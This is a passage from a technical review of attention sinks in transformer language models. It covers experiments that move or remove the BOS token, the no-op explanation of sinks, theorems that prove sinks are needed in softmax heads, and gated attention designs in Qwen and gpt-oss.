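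If several circuits can produce a sink, an explanation found in one model needs to be tested again in others. Unit 7890 matters in LLaMA-2, but the corresponding units in Llama-3-8B are 198 and 2427. Setting query biases to zero can't weaken a sink in a model that has no query biases. Removing a component before training may not prevent a sink, because the network can learn another way to produce one, as the DynamicTanh models did without RMSNorm.

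## Whether the role belongs to the position or to the token

Llama and Mistral models normally have a BOS token at position 0, so an attention sink there could be due to the position or the token. Researchers have separated the two effects by moving the BOS token, removing it, and replacing it with other tokens.

### Three claims

The position claim is that the role belongs to the first position in the sequence, whatever token is there. The token claim is that it belongs to a particular token, such as BOS, wherever that token appears. The condition claim is that it belongs to a state that any token could reach at any position, but that tokens at position 0 reach most reliably.

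The condition claim can't be tested without specifying the condition. The obvious candidate is that a token can attend only to itself, as the causal mask requires at position 0. If we use that condition, the claims predict sinks in the following places.

| Test | Position claim | Token claim | Condition claim (self-only attention) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOS moved to the middle | Position 0 | Wherever BOS is | Position 0 |
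| BOS removed | Position 0 | Nowhere | Position 0 |
| Ordinary token in the middle forced to attend only to itself | Position 0 | Wherever BOS is | Position 0 and the forced token |

In the test in the last row, forcing the 16th token to attend only to itself turned it into a strong sink in four of five models. This favours the condition claim, but it doesn't show what else can produce a sink in ordinary use, and BOS may have an effect of its own.

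### Almost any token can take the role at position 0

Sun and colleagues placed every item in the vocabulary at position 0 and checked whether it developed massive activations.

| Model | Vocabulary | Tokens without massive activations | Share with massive activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 113 | 99.65% |
| Llama 2 13B | 32,000 | 111 | 99.65% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 300 | 99.77% |
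| Qwen2.5 7B | 152,064 | 2,477 | 98.40% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 152,064 | 2,419 | 98.40% |
| Qwen3 8B | 151,936 | 106 | 99.93% |
| Qwen3 14B | 151,936 | 112 | 99.93% |

The same tokens rarely developed massive activations at later positions. Most of the exceptions are rare characters from scripts with little training data. Their embeddings are still close to their initial random values, probably because training seldom updated them.

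In these seven models, the role doesn't require BOS or any other special token. But the test can't separate the position claim from the condition claim, because any token at position 0 also attends only to itself. The test also leaves out Mistral, which behaves differently in the tests below.

### Moving the BOS token

*It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* describes an experiment that swaps the BOS token with the 16th token of a 64-token text, so that the first position holds an ordinary token. The table gives sink rates at the usual threshold of 0.3, averaged over 100 Wikipedia texts.

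| Model | 1st place, normal | 1st place, after swap | 16th place, normal | 16th place, after swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 93.2% | 91.8% | 0.01% | 76.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 98.8% | 88.6% | 0% | 43.1% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 98.3% | 16.8% | 0% | 63.8% |

In the Llama models, both places become sinks, often in the same head. The two rates for Llama-2-7B add up to 168%, so at least 68% of its heads give both places an average attention above 0.3. For Llama-3.2-3B, the share is at least 32%. In Mistral, the sink role mostly moves with the BOS token.

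This comparison favors the first position because the first 15 queries come before the moved BOS token and can't attend to it. If a head puts all the attention from those queries on the first position, an average of only 9% from the other 49 is enough to pass the threshold. The Llama rates for the first position may therefore overstate how much attention it keeps once a BOS token is available.

A BOS token moved to a later position still becomes a sink even though it can attend to 15 earlier tokens, so a token doesn't have to be limited to attending to itself to become one. In Llama-2-7B, *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* reports massive activations on the moved token from layer 2 and a sink from layer 3. Both normally appear on the first token at the same layers, which suggests that the BOS embedding and self-only attention lead to the same later steps.

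### Removing the BOS token

When Peng and colleagues removed the BOS token, the Llama models lost their sink only in the first two layers. The average sink across all layers therefore fell just a little, from 93.7% to 89.4% in Llama 3.1-8B and from 90.3% to 79.5% in Llama 3.2-1B. Mistral lost almost its entire sink, and no later layer restored it.

Peng and colleagues attribute Mistral's reliance on the BOS embedding to windowed attention. If a model trains on texts of 32,000 tokens with a window of 4,000, only one query in eight can attend directly to position 0, so marking that position is less useful.

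This account is incomplete, because a query that cannot attend to position 0 cannot attend to a BOS token there either. Relying on the BOS embedding would make more sense if training texts also contained BOS tokens at later positions, for instance at the start of each document. Windowed attention is also not enough by itself to remove the role of position 0. Gu and colleagues trained small models with windowed attention on texts without a BOS token, and these models still had a sink at position 0 for queries that could attend to it.

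Removing BOS lowered Mistral's loss slightly, from 2.44 to 2.39, but raised Llama 3.1-8B's from 2.66 to 2.79. One possible reason Mistral's loss didn't rise is that its sink moves to the first period, where *House of Cards* located it. A sink rate for position 0 doesn't measure sinks there.

Gu and colleagues measured a sink rate of 75% for Mistral-7B on random tokens, which fits poorly with these findings. If no BOS token preceded the random tokens, that rate is far above the 2% to 3% that the later studies found in ordinary text.

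### How training decides between them

Barbero and colleagues offer evidence for a different explanation, based on how developers prepare training texts. Developers usually join documents into one long string and cut it into sequences of equal length, so a sequence often starts in the middle of a document. Barbero and colleagues trained models with 120 million parameters on 30 billion tokens, varying the use of BOS and whether tokens could attend to earlier documents in the same sequence. They then tested each model with and without a special token at the start.

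| Training | Sink rate with BOS | Sink rate without BOS | Loss with BOS | Loss without BOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No BOS, end-of-document tokens only | 65.10% | 65.15% | 2.69 | 2.70 |
| BOS always at position 0 | 90.84% | 0.05% | 2.69 | 7.56 |
| BOS before each document, documents kept separate | 83.33% | 50.24% | 2.67 | 2.68 |
| BOS always at position 0, documents kept separate | 90.56% | 0.00% | 2.67 | 7.78 |

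In the first row, the end-of-document token served as BOS during testing.

If BOS always comes first in training, the model can rely entirely on the BOS embedding, and it fails when that embedding is missing. If the first token varies, the model has to learn a method that works for many tokens. This was the case for Llama 2, whose training sequences usually began with an arbitrary token.

A fixed BOS token would explain why Mistral loses its sink, even if windows play no part. It wouldn't explain why Mistral's loss stays low when the loss of the models in the table nearly tripled. Neither the BOS token nor the windows fully explain Mistral's behavior, and Mistral may have learned to fall back on other tokens.

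Changes to the training data can even take the role away from position 0. Gu and colleagues did this in models with about 60 million parameters by replacing the tokens at certain positions with random ones in every training sequence.

| Positions with random tokens | Sink rate at position 0 | Sink rate at position 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.18% | not given |
| 0 | 27.03% | not given |
| 1 | 20.99% | not given |
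| 0 and 1 | 1.98% | 14.08% |

In the last row, position 0 still attends only to itself but loses most of its role to a neighbour that can attend to two tokens. Gu and colleagues don't explain the shift. They also placed one fixed token at position 1 or 2 throughout training, and the sink always formed on that token instead of the first. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) describes a similar result with a fixed mask token near the start of the sequence. So self-only attention is not necessary for the role, nor is it sufficient in every model. The sink can form more easily on a token that is the same in every training text.

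In GPT-2, the sink role can move to another place along with the first positional embedding. Gu and colleagues tested GPT2-XL on texts made of one repeated token, where the first place had a sink rate of 62.28%. When they swapped the first and fifth positional embeddings, the fifth place had a rate of 57.63% and the first only 1.44%. This supports the claim that the role belongs to the position only if "position" means the positional embedding added to a token, because the first place loses the role when it loses that embedding.

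### The case for the token claim

Ruscio and colleagues conclude that sinks follow the token. They measured sinks in 256-token texts by averaging the attention each head gives to a position and reporting the highest average among the heads.

| Model | Change | Position measured | Highest average attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | BOS moved to position 8 | 8 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | BOS moved to position 8 | 0 | 0.59 |
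| Llama-3.2-1B | BOS replaced by a random token | 0 | below 0.05 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | None | 0 | 0.27 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | BOS moved to position 8 | 8 | 0.94 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | BOS replaced by a random token | 0 | below 0.40 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | None (the model has no BOS) | 0 | 1.00 |

The results for the moved BOS token agree with the other studies, but the studies conflict on the third row. Peng and colleagues found that about 79% of heads in the same Llama model had a sink at position 0 without BOS, while Ruscio and colleagues found no head that gave even 5% of its attention to a random token in that position.

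The choice of metric can't explain this, because the sink rate in a layer must be zero if the highest average in that layer is below 0.05. Text length probably can't explain it either. When the 16th token in Llama-3.2-3B was forced to attend only to itself, it became a sink in 74% of heads with 64-token texts and still in 67% with 256-token texts.

The replacement tokens differed slightly. Peng and colleagues let the text begin with its own first word, whereas Ruscio and colleagues drew an uncommon token from part of the vocabulary. But in the closely related Llama 3 8B, fewer than 0.3% of tokens fail to develop massive activations at position 0, so a token drawn at random should rarely be one of them.

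A difference in layers may better explain the contradiction. Without BOS, Llama-3.2-1B has no sink in its first two layers and a strong one afterwards. Ruscio and colleagues define their measure for each layer but don't report which layer these values come from. In a layer without a sink, a head that spread its attention evenly would give position 0 an average of 0.024 in texts of this length, which is compatible with a maximum below 0.05. The Mistral value of 0.27 also suggests an unusual layer, because other studies found that 87% to 98% of that model's heads exceed 0.3 with BOS in place. This explanation remains a guess until someone repeats the test at every layer.

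Other values in the same table count against the token claim. With BOS at position 8, position 0 of the Llama model still receives 0.59, and the eight of 256 queries that come before BOS can account for at most 0.03 of that. Position 0 therefore keeps a strong sink even when BOS is later in the sequence and competes for attention. The Mistral replacement test is inconclusive, since a value "below 0.40" could be higher than the original 0.27. Qwen has a nearly perfect sink without any BOS token. Ruscio and colleagues describe this as a fallback for when no earlier token competes for the role, but it is hard to say that a sink follows the token if it forms on whatever token comes first.

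In a further test on Llama-3.2-3B, they measured how much attention scores depend on absolute position after accounting for the distance between tokens. With the causal mask removed, replacing the BOS embedding with a random token's reduced this dependence by 40% for the first five queries. The BOS embedding therefore has a partial effect, but the test can't show how much the first position contributes under normal conditions, because removing the mask also ends self-only attention at position 0.

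The evidence supports a narrower conclusion. A BOS token is enough to create a sink in the Llama and Mistral models tested, even in the middle of a text, but only some models need one for a sink at position 0.

### Periods and line breaks

Delimiters are the hardest case for all three claims to explain. In some models, periods and line breaks become sinks in the middle of a text, where the causal mask doesn't isolate them. They aren't BOS tokens, and not every delimiter becomes a sink.

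Sun and colleagues argue that these tokens isolate themselves. Their embeddings point in nearly the same direction as the vector of RMSNorm's learned scales, so their large entries fall in channels with large scales and the normalised vector is unusually long. For example, with two channels and scales of 2 and 0.5, RMSNorm turns (1, 0) into (2.83, 0) but (0, 1) into (0, 0.71).

A longer vector can make a token attend more to itself. Both the query and the key in a token's score with itself come from that vector, so doubling its length quadruples that score but only doubles the token's scores with other tokens. Suppose a token's scores with itself and ten earlier tokens are all 1, so that 9% of its attention goes to itself. If its vector doubles in length, the scores become 4 and 2, and the share rises to 42%. If the length triples, the share is 98%. The token then receives almost only its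 own value vector, much as it would at position 0, and the feed-forward block can amplify the result in the same way.

This extends the condition claim to the middle of a text, but leaves two gaps. First, Yona and colleagues found that tokens in the first layer of LLaMA-2 tend not to attend to themselves, and a token's score with itself in that layer is close to zero however long its vector is. Delimiters must therefore either be exceptions or attend to themselves mainly in the second layer. Second, the account doesn't explain why LLaMA2-7B has massive activations at the first period or line break and not at later ones. Every period has the same embedding, so in the first layer a second period would receive the same value vector whether it attended to itself or to the first.

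Forcing other tokens to attend only to themselves shows only that isolation can produce a sink. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* leaves open whether the same mechanism explains the sinks that occur naturally in the middle of a text. A direct test would stop a period from attending to itself in the early layers and check whether it still became a sink.

*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) shows both kinds of sink in OLMo, a model trained without a BOS token. In "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", many heads in layer 24 divided their attention between the first token and the first delimiter, even when the words were in random order. The paper concludes that position and token meaning both matter, but meaning matters more. One short example can't establish which matters more, though the result is difficult to explain by position alone.

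### The condition that fits the evidence

The evidence favours the claim that the role belongs to any token that meets a certain condition, but that condition is broader than attending only to itself. In Llama-like models, a token takes on the role when its vector, on entering an early feed-forward block, points close enough to the direction that the block amplifies. Almost any token at position 0 meets this condition because it attends only to itself. A BOS token can meet it because of its own embedding, and some delimiters probably meet it by attending mostly to themselves. Training determines which of these ways a model learns, so without BOS, most Llama and Qwen models still have a sink at position 0, while Mistral and models trained with a fixed BOS token largely lose it.

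## Attending to the first token as a way of doing nothing

Self-only attention and BOS embeddings explain how a token can become a sink, but not why training gives so many heads one. The usual answer is that a sink lets a head do nothing. Many heads are useful only on some inputs, but a head can't lower all its attention weights at once on the others, because softmax makes them sum to 1. It can instead put nearly all its weight on one token whose value vector is close to zero, which adds almost nothing to the residual stream. This behaviour is called a no-op, after the computer instruction that has no effect.

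For example, suppose ordinary value vectors have length 1 and the one at position 0 has length 0.05. If a head gives position 0 a weight of 0.95, its output has length at most 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 0.10.

### Two proposals from 2023

Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, made this argument while looking for a way to store a model's activations as 8-bit integers, which have only 256 levels. If those levels cover the range from −2,000 to 2,000, they are about 16 apart, and ordinary values near 1 round to zero.

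"Quantizable Transformers: Removing Outliers by Helping Attention Heads Do Nothing" traces the extreme values to no-ops, in which a head leaves the residual stream unchanged. To do this, the head needs weights of zero on every token with a substantial value vector, but softmax weights only approach zero. A token that scores 5 below the sink still gets 0.7% of the sink's weight, and one that scores 10 below gets 0.005%. Training therefore keeps pushing the scores apart, which causes outliers in other parts of the network.

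Bondarenko and colleagues tried two remedies. One, clipped softmax, stretches the attention weights slightly beyond the range from 0 to 1 and cuts off the excess, so a weight can be exactly zero. The other multiplies a head's output by a gate. Both made the outliers much smaller in BERT, in the language model OPT and in vision transformers, and performance stayed the same or improved.

Miller (2023), in *Attention Is Off By One*, a blog post from the same summer, called the softmax in the attention formula a bug. The fix associated with the post adds 1 to the denominator:

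$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{1 + \sum_{m=0}^{i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

Adding 1 to the softmax denominator lets the attention weights sum to less than 1. If 1,000 keys all score −10, their exponentials add up to 0.045, and the weights sum to 0.045 / 1.045 ≈ 0.04. When some scores are high, the extra 1 makes little difference. For five keys with scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the weights still sum to 0.996. The added 1 acts like an extra key that always scores 0 and has a value vector of zero, so every head has a built-in sink that doesn't take up a token.

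### How short the sink's value vector must be

A head can give a sink 95% of its attention and still change the residual stream a great deal if the sink's value vector is long. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, derive how short that vector must be in a true no-op. Suppose that certain queries each give the sink a weight of at least $1-\epsilon$, that the head's output for them has a length of at most $\delta$, and that no value vector is longer than $V$. If $a$ is the sink's weight for one such query, the output is

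$$o = a\,v_s + r, \qquad \lVert r\rVert \le (1-a)V \le \epsilon V$$

Here $v_s$ is the sink's value vector and $r$ is the contribution of all other tokens, whose weights total $1-a$. Since $a\,v_s = o - r$, and a difference between two vectors is never longer than their lengths added together,

$$(1-\epsilon)\lVert v_s\rVert \le a\lVert v_s\rVert = \lVert o - r\rVert \le \delta + \epsilon V$$

Dividing by $1-\epsilon$ gives the bound:

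$$\lVert v_s\rVert \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V}{1-\epsilon}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.05$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $V = 1$, the right-hand side is 0.06 / 0.95 ≈ 0.06, so the sink's value vector can be at most about 6% as long as the longest one allowed. The other tokens couldn't cancel a longer vector, because they share only 5% of the attention weight. The bound weakens quickly as attention to the sink falls.

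| Minimum attention to the sink | Maximum length of its value vector |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.02 |
| 95% | 0.06 |
| 80% | 0.26 |
| 50% | 1.02 |

The last row imposes no limit, since no value vector in this example is longer than 1. The usual threshold for the sink rate, 0.3, is too low for the bound to be informative. A high sink rate therefore can't show that heads perform no-ops, and some sinks do have long value vectors. However, *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* reports that in Llama 3.1-8B the BOS token's value vectors are on average much shorter than those of other tokens.

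Fesser and colleagues also trained a small attention layer on sequences of 32 random vectors. For some tokens the layer had to return its input unchanged, so the head had to add nothing (a no-op). For the others it had to return zero, so the head had to cancel the input. Tokens that needed a no-op put 99.3% of their attention on position 0, and the others put 1.2% there. The sink's value vector had a length of 0.063, compared with 7.87 for an ordinary one. They then changed the trained layer in several ways and measured the mean squared error.

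| Change | Error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.019 |
| Sink's value vector set to zero | 0.019 |
| Sink's value vector replaced by an ordinary one | 0.500 |
| Attention to the sink blocked | 0.144 |

Attention to position 0 thus matters because the value vector there is nearly zero. In a related task, sinks formed fastest when about half of the tokens needed a no-op, but they also formed when 10% or 90% did. They formed even when the head only had to weaken its output. These tasks reward no-ops by design, so they show that training finds this solution when it is useful, but not whether it is useful to language models.

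### Two heads in real models

Some heads in language models seem to be useful only occasionally. Barbero and colleagues describe one in the first layer of Gemma 7B. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it, and otherwise it attends to the BOS token. In "it's", for example, the head would be active at the "s". In their example text, the BOS token has the shortest value vector in this head and the apostrophe has the longest. The head therefore works like an if-else statement, making a large update after an apostrophe and almost none elsewhere.

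Another head, number 25 in layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, attends to many different tokens in code from GitHub but concentrates its attention on position 0 in Wikipedia articles. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* calls these states active and dormant. When the researchers set the head's output to zero, the model's loss rose clearly on code but barely changed on Wikipedia text.

This second result matters because an attention pattern alone can't show that a head is idle. It also shows how much one head's contribution can vary between inputs. The researchers found many other heads that switch between the two states but chose this one because its condition is easy to describe. Most heads probably have less obvious conditions.

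### Why high attention and short values develop together

*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* studies how training could produce such a head, using artificial text made of 64 different characters. After most characters, the next one is random, with probabilities that depend only on the current character. But "t", "e" and the space are each followed by a copy of the character that came before it, so "a", "t" is followed by another "a".

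A one-layer model divides this task between its two blocks. The feed-forward block predicts what follows ordinary characters, which requires only the current character. The attention head is needed only after the three trigger characters, where it attends to the previous position. Everywhere else it attends to the BOS token. Without the attention head, the model copied worse than random guessing, but its other predictions were unaffected.

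The sink develops through a feedback loop:

1. At ordinary characters, most value vectors that the head could add would make the prediction worse, so training raises the score of the token that does the least harm.
2. Once this token receives most of the attention, its own value vector is the main source of the remaining error, so training shortens that vector.
3. The shorter vector makes the token an even better target, which raises its score further.

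The causal mask favours the BOS token in this process because every query can attend to it. In a simplified version of the model, the sink's lead $\lambda$ over the other scores grows more slowly the larger it already is:

$$\frac{d\lambda}{dt} \propto e^{-2\lambda}, \qquad \lambda(t) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\ln t$$

A hundred times more training adds about 2.3 to the lead, which makes the sink's weight ten times larger relative to the rest. Sinks should therefore keep getting stronger, though more and more slowly, long after the model has learned the task. Similarly, in layer 24 of OLMo, the attention lead of the sink tokens grew roughly logarithmically between training steps 10,000 and 100,000, while their value vectors shrank.

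### A task that requires a sink

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proves that for one task, no training method can avoid sinks. Each input begins with a BOS token, and one later token is a trigger. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all token vectors so far, excluding BOS, and at every other position it must output zero.

The first theorem covers a single softmax head. However close to 1 a chosen weight is, there is an error level below which every such model gives the BOS token at least that weight at all non-trigger positions, for nearly all inputs. The proof is by contradiction, and goes roughly as follows:

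1. Suppose the error is tiny but the head often gives an ordinary token a noticeable weight at a position where the output should be zero.
2. At position 0, the BOS token attends only to itself and must produce zero, so its value vector is almost zero. It can't cancel anything.
3. In a sequence of BOS and one ordinary token, that token's weight times its value vector must therefore be almost zero as well. Adding more tokens can only lower existing weights, so by the same reasoning this holds in longer sequences too.
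4. A token that gets a noticeable weight must then have a value vector close to zero, and this applies to a substantial share of ordinary tokens.
5. Among these tokens are two that clearly differ in one channel. If each is placed before the same trigger, the correct averages differ, but the head can't tell the two tokens apart because both value vectors are almost zero.

The head would therefore fail at the trigger, which contradicts the assumption that its error is tiny. The head can only produce zero and still preserve information about ordinary tokens by attending to BOS.

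The second theorem extends this to several layers, but its conclusion is weaker. For nearly all inputs, at least one layer must put almost all of its attention on BOS in at least one place.

The third theorem shows that the requirement comes from normalisation. It replaces softmax with a ReLU, which turns negative scores into zero, and divides by the number of tokens other than BOS instead of by the total of the weights:

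$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\max(0,\, s_{ij})}{i}$$

A head can then solve the task perfectly without attending to BOS. It gives every token except BOS a score of 1 when the query is the trigger and 0 when it isn't. The weights form an exact average at the trigger and are all zero elsewhere. The first proof, by contrast, applies to any kind of attention in which the weights always sum to at least some fixed positive amount and adding tokens never raises existing weights.

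Trained models behaved as the theorems predict. At non-trigger positions in 16-token sequences, a softmax head put nearly all its attention on BOS, while a ReLU head put almost none there. The two heads solved the task about equally well. In a softmax model with four layers and four heads per layer, at least one head had no sink, which the second theorem allows.

The theorems don't prove that a language model needs sinks, because they cover only stacks of single attention heads without a residual stream or feed-forward blocks. In a full transformer, another head or a later block could cancel an unwanted output. The task also requires an output of zero, whereas predicting text requires only good predictions, so the theorems assume that no-ops are useful. They do show that if a softmax head has to output zero on most inputs and respond to content on others, a sink is the natural solution rather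 than a quirk of training.

### The sink as a gate

A sink with a value vector of zero is mathematically equivalent to a gate. Let $S_i = \sum_{j \ge 1} e^{s_{ij}}$ be the total of the exponentials for all tokens except the sink at position 0. The output of the head is then

$$z_i = (1-\alpha_{i0}) \sum_{j\ge 1} \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{S_i}\, v_j, \qquad 1-\alpha_{i0} = \sigma(\ln S_i - s_{i0})$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the sigmoid. The sum is what the head would produce if the sink didn't exist. The factor in front is a number between 0 and 1 that scales the result, with a separate value for each head and each query. It approaches 1 when other tokens score well above the sink and 0 when none do.

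If sinks exist to let a head do nothing, a head with a gate that varies with the input should not need one. A gate that doesn't vary with the input should make no difference, because the head's output matrix can already multiply the output by a fixed number. Sun and colleagues tested both kinds of gate in their 7-billion-parameter models.

| Gate depends on | Number of gates | Perplexity | Sink rate |
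|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | none | 10.1 | 46.0% |
| Current residual stream | One per channel | 10.0 | 4.5% |
| Current residual stream | One per head | 10.1 | 6.4% |
| Current residual stream | One per token | 10.2 | 31.2% |
| Nothing (fixed) | One per channel | 10.1 | 42.2% |
| Nothing (fixed) | One per head | 10.1 | 41.3% |
| Nothing (fixed) | A single gate | 10.2 | 44.3% |
| Position only | not given | 10.1 | 41.1% |
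| Token embedding only | not given | 10.0 | 31.1% |

As expected, the fixed gates leave the sink rate above 40%. The gate that depends on the token's embedding lowers it somewhat more, perhaps because, for some heads, the token's identity is enough to tell whether the head is useful. The apostrophe head is almost an example, but it depends on the previous token rather than the current one.

*Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, from Alibaba's Qwen team, reports similar results for models with 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of which are active for each token. The last column below shows the average share of attention the first token receives, not a sink rate.

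| Gate | Perplexity | Attention to first token |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.026 | 46.7% |
| One per channel | 5.761 | 4.8% |
| One per head | 5.792 | 7.3% |
| One per channel, shared by all heads | 5.801 | 30.1% |
| On the value vectors | 5.820 | 29.7% |
| Fixed | 5.917 | 36.4% |
| One per channel, limited to values from 0.5 to 1 | 5.900 | 45.1% |

The gate in the last row responds to the input just like the one in the second row, but it can never reduce the output by more than half, and the sink remains almost as strong as without a gate. The ordinary gates have values mostly close to zero, with an average of 0.116 in the per-channel version. Sinks therefore disappear because a head has another way to switch off its output, not merely because the architecture has an additional component.

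The gate on the value vectors helps less for a similar reason. It depends only on the attended token, so it can't suppress that token for one query but not another.

The Qwen team attributes part of the lower perplexity to the gate's non-linearity, since the value and output matrices otherwise combine into a single linear map. This can't explain why the fixed gate, which is linear once training is over, still lowered perplexity by 0.11, about 40% of the full improvement. Some of the benefit must come from easier training or from chance, so the figures don't show how much a model gains from losing its sinks.

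### Training only on long contexts

Sun and colleagues observed that sink heads mostly attend to tokens near the query, and suggested that the sink helps these heads ignore distant text.

A sink can do this by acting as a threshold. It can't favour near tokens over distant ones, because it reduces the weights of all other tokens by the same factor. Suppose a head gives high scores to a certain kind of token nearby, and 4,000 distant tokens each score 0. If no nearby token matches, the distant tokens together receive all the attention without a sink, but only 15% with a sink that scores 10, so the sink suppresses most of the noise. If a nearby token matches and scores 13, the sink only reduces that token's share of the attention from 99% to 94%.

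To test the idea, Sun and colleagues changed which predictions counted towards the training loss. In some models, predictions with little preceding text didn't count.

| Positions that count in training | Perplexity | Sink rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 12.4 | 42.1% |
| 1 to 1,024 | 10.6 | 46.3% |
| 1 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 46.0% |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 10.1 | 8.0% |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% |
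| 2,048 to 6,144 | 10.0 | 5.8% |

The sink rate hardly depends on the maximum context length but drops sharply when short contexts are excluded. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks come mainly from training on short contexts. In their account, a model that must handle both short and long contexts uses the first token as a reference point because it is always available and takes little computation to use.

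These measurements are not quite enough to establish this. A local head has more distant text to ignore in a long context than in a short one, so the threshold idea alone would predict more sinks in the last four rows. Those four models may also have sinks at their training lengths that don't appear in the 64-token test texts. Measuring all seven models on texts of several thousand tokens would settle the question.

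### The over-mixing account

Barbero and colleagues argue that no-ops help the network as a whole because sinks slow over-mixing, their term for token vectors becoming hard to tell apart after repeated attention. Each layer mixes information between tokens that earlier layers have already mixed. In simplified networks without residual connections, this makes the vectors at all positions converge to the same vector. Real models avoid this extreme, but over-mixing can still occur in very deep networks or very long texts.

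They measure mixing by how much a small change to token $i$ at the input affects the vector of token $j$ after $L$ layers. This sensitivity has an upper bound:

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial h_j^{(L)}}{\partial h_i^{(0)}} \right\rVert \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j} \bar\alpha^{(1)} \bar\alpha^{(2)} \cdots \bar\alpha^{(L)}$$

A path goes from token $i$ to token $j$, and at each layer it either moves to a later token or stays in place. Each $\bar\alpha$ is the attention weight for one step of the path, summed over all heads, plus a contribution from the residual stream if the path stays in place. $C$ is a constant that depends on the model's weights.

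Suppose a change to a token after the first spreads through two attention steps, each with a weight of 0.3, so the product of the weights is 0.09. If a sink takes 90% of the attention at each step, the weights drop to 0.03 and their product to 0.0009. The change can't spread through the sink itself, because position 0 receives nothing from later tokens.

More layers, more heads and longer texts all add paths, so Barbero and colleagues expected stronger sinks in large models and in models trained on long contexts. Measurements in the three Llama 3.1 models described earlier fit the prediction about model size, and measurements in their own 120-million-parameter models fit the one about context length.

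The second prediction fits Sun and colleagues' results poorly. Their 7-billion-parameter model had a sink rate of 42.1% with contexts of at most 256 tokens, and contexts 16 times longer raised it only to 46.0%. These models are much larger and were trained on 20 times as many tokens, which might be enough to produce sinks even at short lengths. Still, context length seems to matter less than the over-mixing account implies.

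An upper bound also doesn't show how large the actual effect is, and this one was derived with the attention weights held constant, even though changing a token alters them too. Barbero and colleagues therefore tested Gemma 7B directly. In a paragraph about Shakespeare, they changed "greatest" to "best" in the phrase "the greatest writer in the English language", which left the number of tokens the same. They compared the vectors at every token and layer before and after the change. With the BOS token in place, the effect stayed fairly contained. Without it, the change affected the other tokens' vectors much more, and attention in the heads they examined was spread more evenly.

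In another test, the model had to add up longer and longer lists of numbers. The token vectors at the last layer stayed further from their average when the prompt included the BOS token than when it didn't, and this difference grew with the length of the prompt.

Both tests remove the sink by removing the BOS token, which also gives the model an input unlike those it was trained on. Models trained with a fixed BOS token can fail badly without one, so the wider spread might be a symptom of general malfunction. A gated model would be a better comparison because it works normally without a sink. If over-mixing is the real problem, changing one word should have a limited effect there too, because the model's gates are mostly near zero and block the same paths as a sink does.

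The over-mixing account is compatible with the no-op argument and explains why a network might benefit from having many heads inactive at once, even when each could contribute something.

### Models with an explicit alternative

Two publicly released model families now have an explicit alternative to the first-token sink. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) lists gated attention in Qwen3-Next and "Sink Attention" in OpenAI's gpt-oss.

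The Qwen design computes its gate from the normalised residual stream $x_i$:

$$z_i' = z_i \odot \sigma(W_g\, x_i)$$

Each head has its own learned matrix $W_g$. If an entry of $W_g x_i$ is −5, the gate reduces the corresponding channel to 0.7% of its value. With one gate per head, the 15-billion-parameter test model gained only 1.6 million weights, and running time rose by less than 2%. Gated models also trained more stably and tolerated higher learning rates.

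In gpt-oss, each head has a learned score $b$ that takes part in the softmax but belongs to no token:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b} + \sum_{m=0}^{i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

With $b = 0$, this is the formula with the added 1. A larger $b$ makes a head inactive unless some token scores high. The weights sum to $\sigma(\ln \sum_m e^{s_{im}} - b)$, so this is also a gate, but it opens only when the query matches some key, whereas Qwen's gate can close even when the match is good.

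A capable model can use such a design. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger model scores 90.0% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 80.1% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Benchmark results can't isolate the effect of one component, though.

A model with a gate can still use its heads poorly. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* compares heads to the experts in a mixture-of-experts model, where only some parts are active for each token. It describes a "head collapse", in which only a fixed subset of heads contributes. Adding a training loss that balanced the heads' contributions improved models with ordinary attention, models with learned sink scores and models with gates.

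### Whether models need something they can lose at no cost

Sun and colleagues conclude that models don't need sinks, since models without them predict text just as well.

Gated models lose the sink but keep its function, which is to switch heads off depending on the input, and they use this ability heavily. When the gate can't close, the sink stays. Ran-Milo concludes from the theorems that penalising attention to BOS while keeping the softmax may harm the model or cause it to build a sink elsewhere.

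Losing the sink can help a model handle longer texts. The Qwen team extended the context of two 1.7-billion-parameter models from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens by rescaling their rotary encodings. On a test of retrieving information from long texts, the ordinary model scored 79.5 and the gated one 79.8 at 32,000 tokens before the extension. At 128,000 tokens after the extension, they scored 31.7 and 58.8. The team suggests that the rescaling disturbs the finely balanced attention scores that a sink depends on, whereas a gate doesn't depend on them.

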